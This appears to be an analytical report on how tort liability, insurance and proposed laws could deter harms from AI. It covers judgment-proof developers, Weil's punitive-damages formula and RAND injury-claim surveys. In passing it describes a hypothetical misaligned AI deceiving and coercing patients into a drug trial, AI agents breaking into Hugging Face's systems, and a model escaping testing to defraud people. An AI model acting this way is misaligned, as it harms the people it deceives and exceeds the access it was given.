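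A claim against the provider matters because a claim against the maker often recovers nothing. A court may award $150,000 against a teenager who will never be able to pay it. In a statement to US senators, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. A provider usually has more money than the maker, and it can block many harmful requests in advance.

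However, victims can identify some makers. A victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to reveal who he is. The maker may also be a classmate or former partner whom she can identify without a court's help. Suing the AI provider also has limits. Some image generators are free to download and run on a home computer, so no company sees the request. Some websites that offer to "undress" people in photographs have hidden owners or operate from abroad.

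The provider may be short of money too. Amir and colleagues point out that a young company can give automated legal advice to thousands of people while owning too little to cover even a fraction of the losses from a systematic error. The problem is worse when a single accident could cost more than a large company is worth.

When several companies are responsible for a harm, the law can make one of them pay the share of another that has no money. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any responsible party, which may then seek contributions from the others. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an AI safety group, would let courts apply this rule to developers, distributors and deployers (the businesses that put an AI system to use). Under the AI LEAD Act, a narrower Senate bill, a deployer could ask the court to drop it from a case if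 the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Neither bill would help a deepfake victim if the anonymous maker is the only person responsible.

### Laws that would make suing easier

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Several lawmakers have proposed changing liability law. Their proposals and two European measures deal mainly with proof.

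| Law or bill | Status | What it makes easier | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Getting evidence; proving a defect and its effects | Noticing the harm; claims for discrimination or purely financial loss |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made fault-based claims easier to prove | Noticing the harm; collecting from a penniless defendant |
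| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, October 2026 | Suing a developer without proving carelessness | Noticing the harm and tracing it to the developer |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, announced October 2026 | Holding companies liable for hacking that no human intended | Tracing the agent; showing that safeguards were inadequate |
| New Jersey A5607 | In an Assembly committee in mid-November 2026 | Suing without proof of carelessness; recovering legal fees | Noticing the harm; claims by people who did not use the chatbot |

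The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries from defective products even if they were careful. A victim with enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose more evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim must still show that the defect or link is likely, and the company can rebut the presumption.

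These rules would help the patient whose hospital's software missed a tumor much more than the other victims described here. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some loss of property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. That excludes a rejected job applicant, someone in Heyneman's position, and a company whose systems an AI agent has entered. A deepfake victim with a diagnosed psychological injury might qualify, but she would have to persuade a court that the image generator was defective.

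The directive makes some allowance for late discovery. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear. AI products on the market by December 9 remain under the 1985 directive.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted hiring as an example of a case the proposal would make easier. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. European discrimination law already shifts the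 burden of proof to an employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but she needs some reason to be suspicious before she will look for those facts.

In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Lawmakers circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) notes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue. A company in Hugging Face's position would not need to find a flaw in the developer's testing procedures, but it would still need to know whose agent had broken in.

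*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced that day. The bill would amend the federal hacking law to address the problem of intent. According to 葉, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Agent operators would be liable for knowingly reckless use. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also bring cases, so enforcement would not depend entirely on victims. Because the developer's duty is one of reasonable care, the parties would still dispute which safeguards it should have used.

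New Jersey's A5607 would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to users. Giella (2026) explains in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that users could recover their actual losses, attorneys' fees and court costs for violations of the bill's requirements. Fee recovery could make small claims worth bringing. A committee approved the bill on October 19, and it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee on November 17.

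The New Jersey bill could also make some claims harder to prove. To protect privacy, it would generally bar companies from keeping chat logs for more than two years. A user who took longer than that to connect an injury to a chatbot might find that the company had deleted the log, which Yao considers the main evidence in such cases. The providers' duty is to avoid injury "to a user", so it might not protect a woman whose classmate used a chatbot to make a deepfake of her.

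### When victims never learn of the harm

Better rules of proof don't help someone who never suspects they were wronged. They can still affect how careful companies are, because companies respond to the total they expect to pay. Without extra damages or fines, a company cannot end up paying for a larger share of the harm than victims notice.

The heating company from the economic models does its $10 million of testing only if it expects to pay for more than about 17 percent of the harm. Suppose for simplicity that everyone who notices the harm sues, and that a new law doubles their chance of winning from 25 to 50 percent.

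| Share of harm noticed | Share paid for before the new law | Share paid for after it | Does the company now test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15% | 30% | Yes |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | No |
| 5% | 1.25% | 2.5% | No |

When victims notice only 10 percent of the harm, the company would not test even if every one of them won. The claim that easier proof does little for hidden harms therefore holds for expensive precautions but is weaker for cheap ones. The company would make the $1 million fix once it expected to pay for about 1.7 percent of the harm, and in the bottom row the new law raises its expected share to at least that level.

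Making harm easier to prove can also help more people notice it. One well-informed victim may sue, obtain the company's records and reveal a problem that affected thousands of others. The court may then have those people notified, as in *Mobley*. A disclosure rule makes that first case more likely to succeed, but it still depends on someone deciding to sue.

Other proposals deal with notice more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). These reports would help victims sue only if regulators told the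 victims or published what they learned.

A third House bill would help organizations identify AI agents on their own networks and find out who is behind them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A federal standards agency would have a year to write the technical standards, which would be voluntary for most organizations. The standards could help a company trace a break-in without waiting for an AI developer to admit its system was involved. A patient or job applicant has no network to monitor, and would need the hospital or employer to tell her that it had used AI.

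## Harms too large for a company to pay for

Even if everyone hurt by an AI system noticed the harm, traced it to the right company, sued at no cost and won, the company could pay only what it has. A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court would award. *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers, 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) are early papers that model how such defendants behave.

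### What a company with limited assets spends on safety

A person with $30,000, in Shavell's example, treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000, because either would take everything he owns. In general, a company with assets A that might do harm H acts as if the harm were the smaller of the two. Under strict liability it chooses the level of care x that minimizes

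x + p(x) × min(A, H)

Here x is also the cost of care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care. Society's costs are x + p(x) × H. When A is smaller than H, the company weighs the cost of care against too small a loss.

Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates how much this can matter with an AI developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose one of three safety programs or have none.

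| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus what the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A strictly liable developer picks the basic program, although the comprehensive one would save about $1.6 billion more than it costs. Even though every victim sues and wins, the developer pays for only a share q = 2.5 percent of the harm, because it does not have the other $195 billion. Cheaper lawyers and easier proof would not raise that share, and multiplying damages by 1/q would only add to a bill the developer already cannot pay.

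The developer would choose the advanced program if it had more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion. A rich developer may therefore take good care to avoid a $200 billion catastrophe even if it could pay for less than a fifth of the damage.

This holds for precautions that make a catastrophe less likely, but precautions that only make it smaller are a harder case. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. The first carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the second, which is more profitable, a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Since the developer would lose everything in either disaster, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Similarly, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues in Noema that if a system kills a million people, any further deaths would make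 no difference to the company's finances.

Limited assets also affect whether a company takes up a dangerous activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of harm. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability would give frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That is plausible for harms a developer could pay for, but the incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds the company's assets.

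Negligence can do better, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts required the advanced program, the developer would compare its $50 million cost with the $60 million it expects to lose under the basic one, and would comply. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but in his own example that incentive is too weak. A developer that does nothing expects to lose only $100 million, so it will not spend $200 million to escape liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants V. Judgment Proof Injurers*, argue that in most cases insolvency is no less of a problem under negligence.

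### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil describes three kinds of harm that courts cannot make anyone pay for. The first is harm that would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. If a million people died and courts valued each life at roughly $10 million, as US regulators do, damages would come to $10 trillion, though Weil notes that tort awards for a death tend to be somewhat lower. The second is a disaster so disruptive that the courts no longer function. The third is human extinction, which would leave no plaintiffs. Extinction would also kill the company's managers, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they would be weighing the risk to their own lives when everyone's lives are at stake.

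Even a company that can pay might not have to. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or bad for society.

### Charging companies for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, before a catastrophe, while the courts still work and the company can still pay. The company would pay for the harm it did and for the catastrophe it risked.

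His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The system turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. A more patient or capable system with the same flaw might have done something far worse.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff would receive:

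S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that courts could not compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is all the compensable harm the system caused. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10 percent. E_A is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

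Suppose releasing the clinical-trial system created a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, so at $10 million per death, the expected harm, N, is $1 billion. The patients' losses total $50 million, and one patient lost $500,000, or 1 percent of that total. If her injury has an average connection to the larger risk, she receives her $500,000 plus 1 percent of N, or $10 million, in punitive damages. If every patient sues, the company pays a total of $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise have ignored.

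Dividing by C_T gives the company a reason to deal with the underlying danger. If the company halved the patients' injuries without reducing the chance of catastrophe, the punitive damages for each remaining dollar of injury would double, and the total would still be $1 billion. To lower its punitive damages, the company would have to make the catastrophe less likely.

### Whether the formula could work in court

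A small case is useful here only if preventing others like it would also reduce the large risk. If a program that only reads medical scans misses a tumor because it was trained on too few examples, fixing that would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems is a much better candidate, because a developer that learned how to prevent such behavior would probably also reduce the risk of a more serious escape.

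Weil's method also depends on victims suing. If the patients who sued had suffered only a tenth of the losses, the company would pay $100 million in punitive damages instead of $1 billion. Unless courts adjust for the missing plaintiffs, the method therefore has the same weakness as ordinary damages when victims do not notice what happened to them.

A jury would have to estimate N, which is much harder than estimating a patient's medical bills. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would use tests to estimate how likely the system is to be capable of it and, if capable, how likely it is to do it. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum, because experts will not think of everything. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed before releasing the system.

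Weil accepts that experts disagree deeply about these risks and that juries will make mistakes. He thinks this matters little as long as the juries' errors are not biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. But limited assets undermine that argument, since a company cannot pay an award larger than its assets in full. Suppose the correct award is $4 billion and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. A developer with $5 billion would pay either $1 billion or $5 billion, which averages $3 billion, $1 billion less than the correct award.

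The problem is much worse for extinction risks. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion at $10 million per death, even without counting future generations. A developer with $5 billion could not pay that either. For the risks that worry Weil most, the punitive damages themselves may be too large to collect.

Existing law would block much of the plan. A developer can create a serious risk without the malice or recklessness that punitive damages generally require. Ramakrishnan expects some developers to meet that standard, for instance if they release a dangerous model and then argue that they had no way to reduce the risk. Under the Supreme Court's rough ceiling of ten times compensatory damages, the patient with a $500,000 loss could receive about $5 million, half of what she would get under the formula. Legislatures could drop the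 recklessness requirement, but the ceiling comes from the Constitution. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls his prescriptions controversial, though he attributes most objections to doubts about catastrophic risk or political feasibility.

Weil concedes several other limits. The most serious, according to *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), is that some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. If a system behaves well until it can do enormous damage, courts have no earlier case in which to award the damages he proposes. In a comment on his proposal, Weil also grants that companies might prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large risk. His formula discourages this by giving more weight to injuries closely connected with the catastrophe, but a company that prevented every compensable injury would pay nothing, however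 dangerous its system remained.

Liability also gives companies little reason to fund safety research that every developer could use, since the company that pays captures only part of the benefit. It seldom covers diffuse harms such as election interference. Foreign developers may keep their assets out of reach, and governments are often immune from suit. Weil still proposed punitive damages in 2026, along with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of a talk he was to give (Harvard College, 2026).

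### Why liability may discourage companies from looking for risks

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence as the best tort rule for frontier AI. He would let a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. But he concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate by itself, because some harms are too large for a company to pay for, and "in certain respects perverse", because it can give developers a reason not to find out how dangerous their models are.

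If a developer tests a model for some danger and the model later hurts someone, the plaintiff's lawyer can use the test record to show that the model was capable of the harm and that the developer knew it, which may lead to punitive damages. Developers may therefore be tempted to skip the test, since without it there is no such record. Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Society is also unusually dependent on AI developers to discover the risks of their own products, because most of the expertise is inside those companies.

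Strict liability would not solve this. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused her injury, so evidence of causation would become even more dangerous to the company. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding how to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. The developer can log what users do if they reach the model through its servers, but if anyone can download the model, victims will find it much harder to show which model the attackers used. Under both strict liability and negligence, this gives the developer a reason to make the model downloadable, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, though, the developer must at least consider that a jury may find that choice careless.

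A developer that has already caused a huge harm may become even more reckless. Years can pass before a court rules, and a developer that expects to be bankrupt by then has little more to lose. It might rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive, which Ramakrishnan calls a "gamble for resurrection".

A defender of liability can answer that failing to run a test that a careful company would have run can itself be negligent. Weil would likewise base punitive damages on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known. Test records can also help defendants. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company cited its testing of the model and its published safety scorecard as evidence of reasonable care. Lawsuits can reveal hidden risks too, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, citing research that found private litigators had helped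 initiate car recalls.

This answer is convincing for dangers that other developers already test for, because a plaintiff can point to the usual test and ask why the company skipped it. It is much weaker for a new danger that only the developer could have discovered. A plaintiff would have to know which test was missing and persuade a jury that the test would have revealed the danger.

To change these incentives, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose harm, did not hire independent evaluators, or omitted a precaution that a comparable competitor used. He also suggests that directors and officers could be personally liable after some catastrophes. He doubts these measures would be enough, and wants officials or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal*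 that such regulation might be premature and that tort law should come first, but he now says highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about models whose behavior nobody knows how to predict. Weil thinks negligence is of little use here, because a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, which held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

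### Everyday harms and frontier development

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks tort law is reasonably well suited to the many ordinary accidents that people and businesses will cause with AI. Courts can judge each case on its facts and adapt the law as new harms appear, so legislators do not have to guess in advance what will go wrong. But he objects to using tort law as the main way to govern frontier development, and especially to making developers pay when customers misuse their models.

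A phone company is not liable when someone commits fraud by telephone. Ball argues that AI will be a similar foundation for other activities, and that a developer cannot pay for everything people do with it. It is also unclear where a developer's liability would stop, because liability usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and almost any misuse of a general form of intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. Juries without technical expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. Plaintiffs would also tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame.

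These arguments apply much less to a developer's own accidents. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding people.

For misuse, he proposes that government license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to join and met the standards would not be liable in tort for customers' misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. But this protection is worth only what a developer would otherwise expect to pay. If the catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example were caused by a customer's misuse, the protection would be worth at most $100 million, so a developer that cared only about the protection would not join a scheme that required the $200 million program.

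In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues against giving tort law a secondary role. He says liability directly addresses the central problem with frontier AI, which is that developers and their customers get most of the benefits while other people bear much of the risk. Liability also lets developers choose their own precautions, which helps if, as Weil thinks, even the leading companies don't know how to make a model safe. This advantage depends on the developer expecting to pay for the harm, so it is weakest for the catastrophes that make frontier AI different from other products.

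### Compulsory insurance

Requiring developers to carry liability insurance would put more money at stake than the developers own. If an insurer agreed to cover the full $200 billion and charged a fair price, the premium would be $4 billion for a developer with no safety program and $200 million for one with the comprehensive program. The developer would then pay for the full expected harm through its premium and would choose the comprehensive program.

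Few companies in that position would buy such a policy voluntarily. With only $5 billion to lose, the developer would spend 97.5 percent of its premium to cover damages it would never have paid itself. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory.

Whether liability insurance makes a developer more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions. In an example from Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. Lowering that chance by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $100 in expected liability. If he has a $500,000 policy and the insurer can observe his precautions, the same reduction saves him $500 in premiums. If the insurer cannot observe them, his premium stays the same and the policy pays for the accident, so he has less reason to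 be careful than if he had no insurance. An insurer can check fairly easily whether an AI developer hired outside evaluators, but would find it harder to tell whether managers took the results seriously.

The amount of available coverage is another limit. Weil said in 2024 that, as he understood it, policies topped out at around $10 billion. That and the developer's own $5 billion would be enough to make the developer choose the advanced program, but well short of the $37.5 billion needed for the comprehensive one. Weil would start by treating harms above a fairly low threshold as uninsurable and addressing them through punitive damages. A developer that could show it had bought a $100 billion policy would raise that threshold to $100 billion.

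Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. That might be right for a dangerous company, but insurers could also turn away a careful one because they had no good way to price the risk. Ball says in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk do not yet exist.

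Requiring a minimum level of assets would avoid the need for an insurer, but it would exclude some companies that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only about $100,000. An owner who could easily pay $100,000 might not have the $2 million a regulator demanded.

Ball suggests that collective insurance, like the federally supported system for nuclear power, may eventually be a solution for catastrophic AI risks. Pooling could provide more coverage than any single policy. But it would also spread the cost of one developer's carelessness across the others, unless each paid according to the risk of its own models.

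## What injured people say they did

Even a company that can afford to compensate everyone it harms will do so only if someone makes it. RAND, an American research organization, has carried out two national surveys of how often injured people seek compensation, one in the late 1980s and one between 2018 and 2020. Neither was about AI. Both started with people who already knew they were hurt or ill and looked at how many reached each stage of the "dispute pyramid", in which fewer and fewer people blame someone for the harm, demand compensation, go to a lawyer, and sue.

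### Accidents in the late 1980s

For the first survey, RAND's interviewers called random telephone numbers to find households where someone had recently had an accident. They interviewed a sample of the victims in detail and called some again to ask about claims. The archived data, Hensler's *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States*, leave out injuries that killed the victim or put her in an institution, injuries from pharmaceutical products, and work-related stress. Omitting deaths could make claims look rarer than they are, because a family that has lost someone may be unusually likely to sue. Omitting drug injuries could make claims look more common than they are, because a patient can easily mistake a drug's side effects for her illness and so never make a claim.

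Hensler, Marquis and colleagues published the first findings in *Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (1991). According to their shorter brief, *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States*, only 19 percent of injured people considered a liability claim. About 10 percent made one, and about 2 percent sued. The 10 percent includes informal demands and insurance claims, according to *We The Plaintiffs* by the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that campaigns against limits on lawsuits.

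The average combines very different rates for car accidents and other injuries. *Real World Torts* (Galanter 1996) reports that people made claims for 44 percent of motor vehicle injuries, 7 percent of work injuries and 3 percent of other injuries. Car accidents accounted for almost two thirds of all claims, which implies that they caused only about 15 percent of the injuries. Hensler and colleagues explain that people hurt in car accidents were more likely to have serious injuries and to blame someone else. A driver hit from behind also knows at once what happened and who did it, which is seldom true of someone harmed by software.

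### Injuries and illnesses in 2017

In February 2018 RAND asked 17,161 adults from a nationally representative internet panel about significant injuries and illnesses that had begun, or come to light, in 2017. A condition counted if, for example, it kept the person from work or school for at least four days, required three or more visits to a doctor or other provider, or led to an emergency room visit or a night in the hospital. Of these adults, 2,967 reported 3,343 such conditions. RAND asked them in May 2018 whom they held responsible and what they had done about it, and asked again in August 2020 because claims can take years to develop.

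Some of the percentages in RAND's account of the results conflict. The table uses RAND's weighted figures, which adjust for who answered the follow-up questions, and converts them to rates per 1,000 conditions.

| Stage | Conditions that got this far | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Significant injury or illness | 1,000 | |
| Blamed someone else, at least in part | 261 | 26% |
| Sought compensation from them | 71 | 27% |
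| Contacted a lawyer | 41 | 58% |
| Hired a lawyer | 31 | 76% |
| Filed a lawsuit | 24 | 77% |

Of the 976 conditions that did not lead to a lawsuit, 739 dropped out because the person blamed nobody, and another 190 because the person blamed someone but did not ask for compensation. About 95 percent of the 976 therefore dropped out before anyone spoke to a lawyer. Felstiner and colleagues had suspected in 1981 that claims disappear mainly at these early stages. The figures fit their view, although many of the people who blamed nobody were surely right that nobody was at fault.

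The upper rows are much less certain than the lower ones because RAND had 2,636 usable answers about responsibility, but only 126 about contacting a lawyer and 74 about hiring one. The fall from 10 percent claiming in the first survey to 7 percent in the second does not show that Americans became more reluctant to claim, because the second survey added illnesses, which are less often anyone's fault.

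Blame was far more common in the settings where people usually sue. Victims held someone else responsible for 52 percent of conditions related to medical treatment, 53 percent of those related to work, 59 percent of those related to products and 65 percent of those related to motor vehicles. When they blamed someone, they sought compensation in 46 to 80 percent of cases. But RAND relied on victims to say what their condition was related to. A patient who did not know that a product had contributed to her illness could not have reported it as a product injury, so the 59 percent figure excludes people who had not made that connection.

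### Why people who blame someone ask for nothing

Nearly three quarters of those who blamed someone never sought compensation. Many told RAND that they had received all the money they needed from other sources, that what happened was just an accident, or that they did not want to start trouble. Others doubted that anyone could prove what had made them ill, or thought the process would take too much effort or money.

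Victims who get enough money from elsewhere have a good reason to stop pursuing a claim. But that money doesn't deter the company responsible unless the health insurer, or whoever else paid, then pursues the company. About 73 percent of people in the second survey used health insurance for their medical expenses.

David Engel, a law professor, found other reasons why injured people do nothing (summarized in University at Buffalo, 2017). Victims often blame themselves, and others blame them too. Films and television portray people who sue as disreputable and their lawyers as worse, and many victims do not want to be that kind of person. People also come to see some injuries as natural even when more care could easily have prevented them, much as the shipyard workers described by Felstiner and colleagues accepted shortness of breath.

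RAND's findings on workers' compensation suggest that injured people are reluctant to claim when they have nobody to blame. American workers can generally collect these benefits without showing that anybody was at fault. Yet only 29 percent of people who said they had been hurt or made ill at work filed for them, and the most common reason for not filing was that it "wasn't anyone's fault". RAND's researchers were puzzled by this. They suggested that workers misunderstand the system, that people feel it is wrong to claim when nobody is to blame, or that the survey had picked up colds and flu caught at work, which the system would not normally cover. Strict liability for AI developers would let victims claim without proving carelessness. If either of the first two explanations is right, it could have less effect on the number of claims than its supporters expect, because some victims would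 still not claim unless they thought someone had been careless.

The severity of a condition made no clear difference to whether people blamed someone for it. Among those who did blame someone, 93 percent sought compensation for conditions they rated "extremely serious", compared with between 26 and 40 percent at each lower rating, from "not serious at all" to "very serious". Only a few conditions can have been rated "extremely serious", because the overall rate of seeking compensation was 27 percent.

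This matters for q, the share of harm a company pays for, because a few severe injuries can account for most of the harm. Suppose a product injures 100 people. Ten of them lose $500,000 each and the other 90 lose $10,000 each, for a total of $5.9 million. If 59 percent of both groups blame the company, and 93 percent of the badly injured and 30 percent of the others then seek compensation, about 21 percent of the victims make a claim, and their losses are about 49 percent of the harm. The company would pay less than that, since some claims fail and others settle for less than the loss, but counting claimants would still make deterrence look much weaker than it is.

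Even if everyone who blamed the company made a claim, the figure could not rise above 59 percent.

### Lawyers who turn cases down

In the second survey, lawyers turned away 53 percent of the injured people who contacted them, compared with 22 percent a generation earlier. Most people who contacted a lawyer still hired one eventually. Some had to try several before one agreed, according to Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the findings for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

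People whom lawyers refused said the lawyers thought it would be too hard or expensive to prove how serious the injury was, what had caused it or who was legally responsible. In other cases, too little money was at stake. Amir and colleagues expect the same difficulties in claims over opaque AI systems, so lawyers would probably refuse AI cases more often than typical injury cases.

The reason refusals have become so much more common is less clear. People in the second survey were more likely to have found their lawyer through advertising and much less likely to have found one through a personal recommendation. Advertising may bring in more people with weak cases, so some of the additional refusals may not be of good claims. The small number of answers is another reason for caution.

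RAND found no relationship between injured people's income and whether they contacted or hired a lawyer, as one would expect where lawyers work for a share of the winnings. Helping poor clients with fees might therefore lead to few additional claims.

### How many of these people had a claim to make

RAND had no independent way to tell whether anyone had done wrong. Most of the conditions were probably nobody's fault, and some of the people who blamed someone were probably mistaken. A claim rate of 7 percent could therefore mean that victims let most wrongs go, or that companies, doctors and drivers were mostly careful. Malpractice researchers have dealt with this problem by having doctors check medical records for errors, but nobody did so for RAND's sample.

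RAND's researchers doubt the reassuring explanation. They think it is at least as plausible that people could not get legal help, did not know what the other party had done, or feared disapproval. They conclude that tort law cannot replace regulation of risky activities, although it is a useful, independent incentive for safety.

Bublick thinks RAND underrates tort law, though she agrees it is no substitute for regulation. Americans suffer tens of millions of significant injuries and illnesses a year, and she considers it a "decent sized footprint" if 2 percent of them result in lawsuits, especially since the worst injuries are the most likely to produce claims. At RAND's rate of 2.4 percent, 40 million injuries and illnesses would lead to nearly a million lawsuits. She suggests that researchers survey the companies that repeatedly injure people and ask how much they spend on avoiding liability.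 That would test deterrence more directly than any survey of victims, provided the companies answered honestly.

Both RAND surveys also cover only harm to health, so a woman rejected for a job because of her age would not appear in either. An older household survey by Richard Miller and Austin Sarat, which Galanter reproduces, covers discrimination. But it starts one stage later than RAND's, with people who already had a grievance, meaning they believed someone had wronged them.

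| Out of 1,000 grievances | Injury | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Complained to the other side | 857 | 294 |
| Had a dispute, because the other side refused | 201 | 216 |
| Used a lawyer | 116 | 29 |
| Filed in court | 38 | 8 |

People who believed they had suffered discrimination were about a third as likely to complain as people with an injury, and about a fifth as likely to go to court. When they did complain, the other side rejected the complaint nearly three quarters of the time, compared with less than a quarter for injuries. The injury figures do not match RAND's results, in which only 27 percent of people who blamed someone sought compensation, so the surveys must have defined grievances or claims differently. The comparison between discrimination and injury is more reliable because both sets of figures come from the same survey. It suggests that AI hiring tools are used in an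 area where people seldom pursue even the wrongs they notice.

### Whether people know that AI was involved

Few people have heard of some of the AI systems that may be judging them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. While 93 percent had heard of driverless cars, only 24 percent had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18 percent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Both were already in use. People who have never heard of such tools are unlikely to suspect that one was involved when they are refused a loan or benefits.

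Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) asked 4,073 American adults about their experience with AI at financial companies. Sixteen percent said that, as far as they knew, they had encountered it in an automated credit decision, compared with 46 percent who had encountered it in a customer service chatbot. Another 23 percent said they had not encountered AI at a financial company as far as they knew, and 16 percent were unsure. Consumer Reports thinks AI probably plays a larger part in people's finances than they realize.

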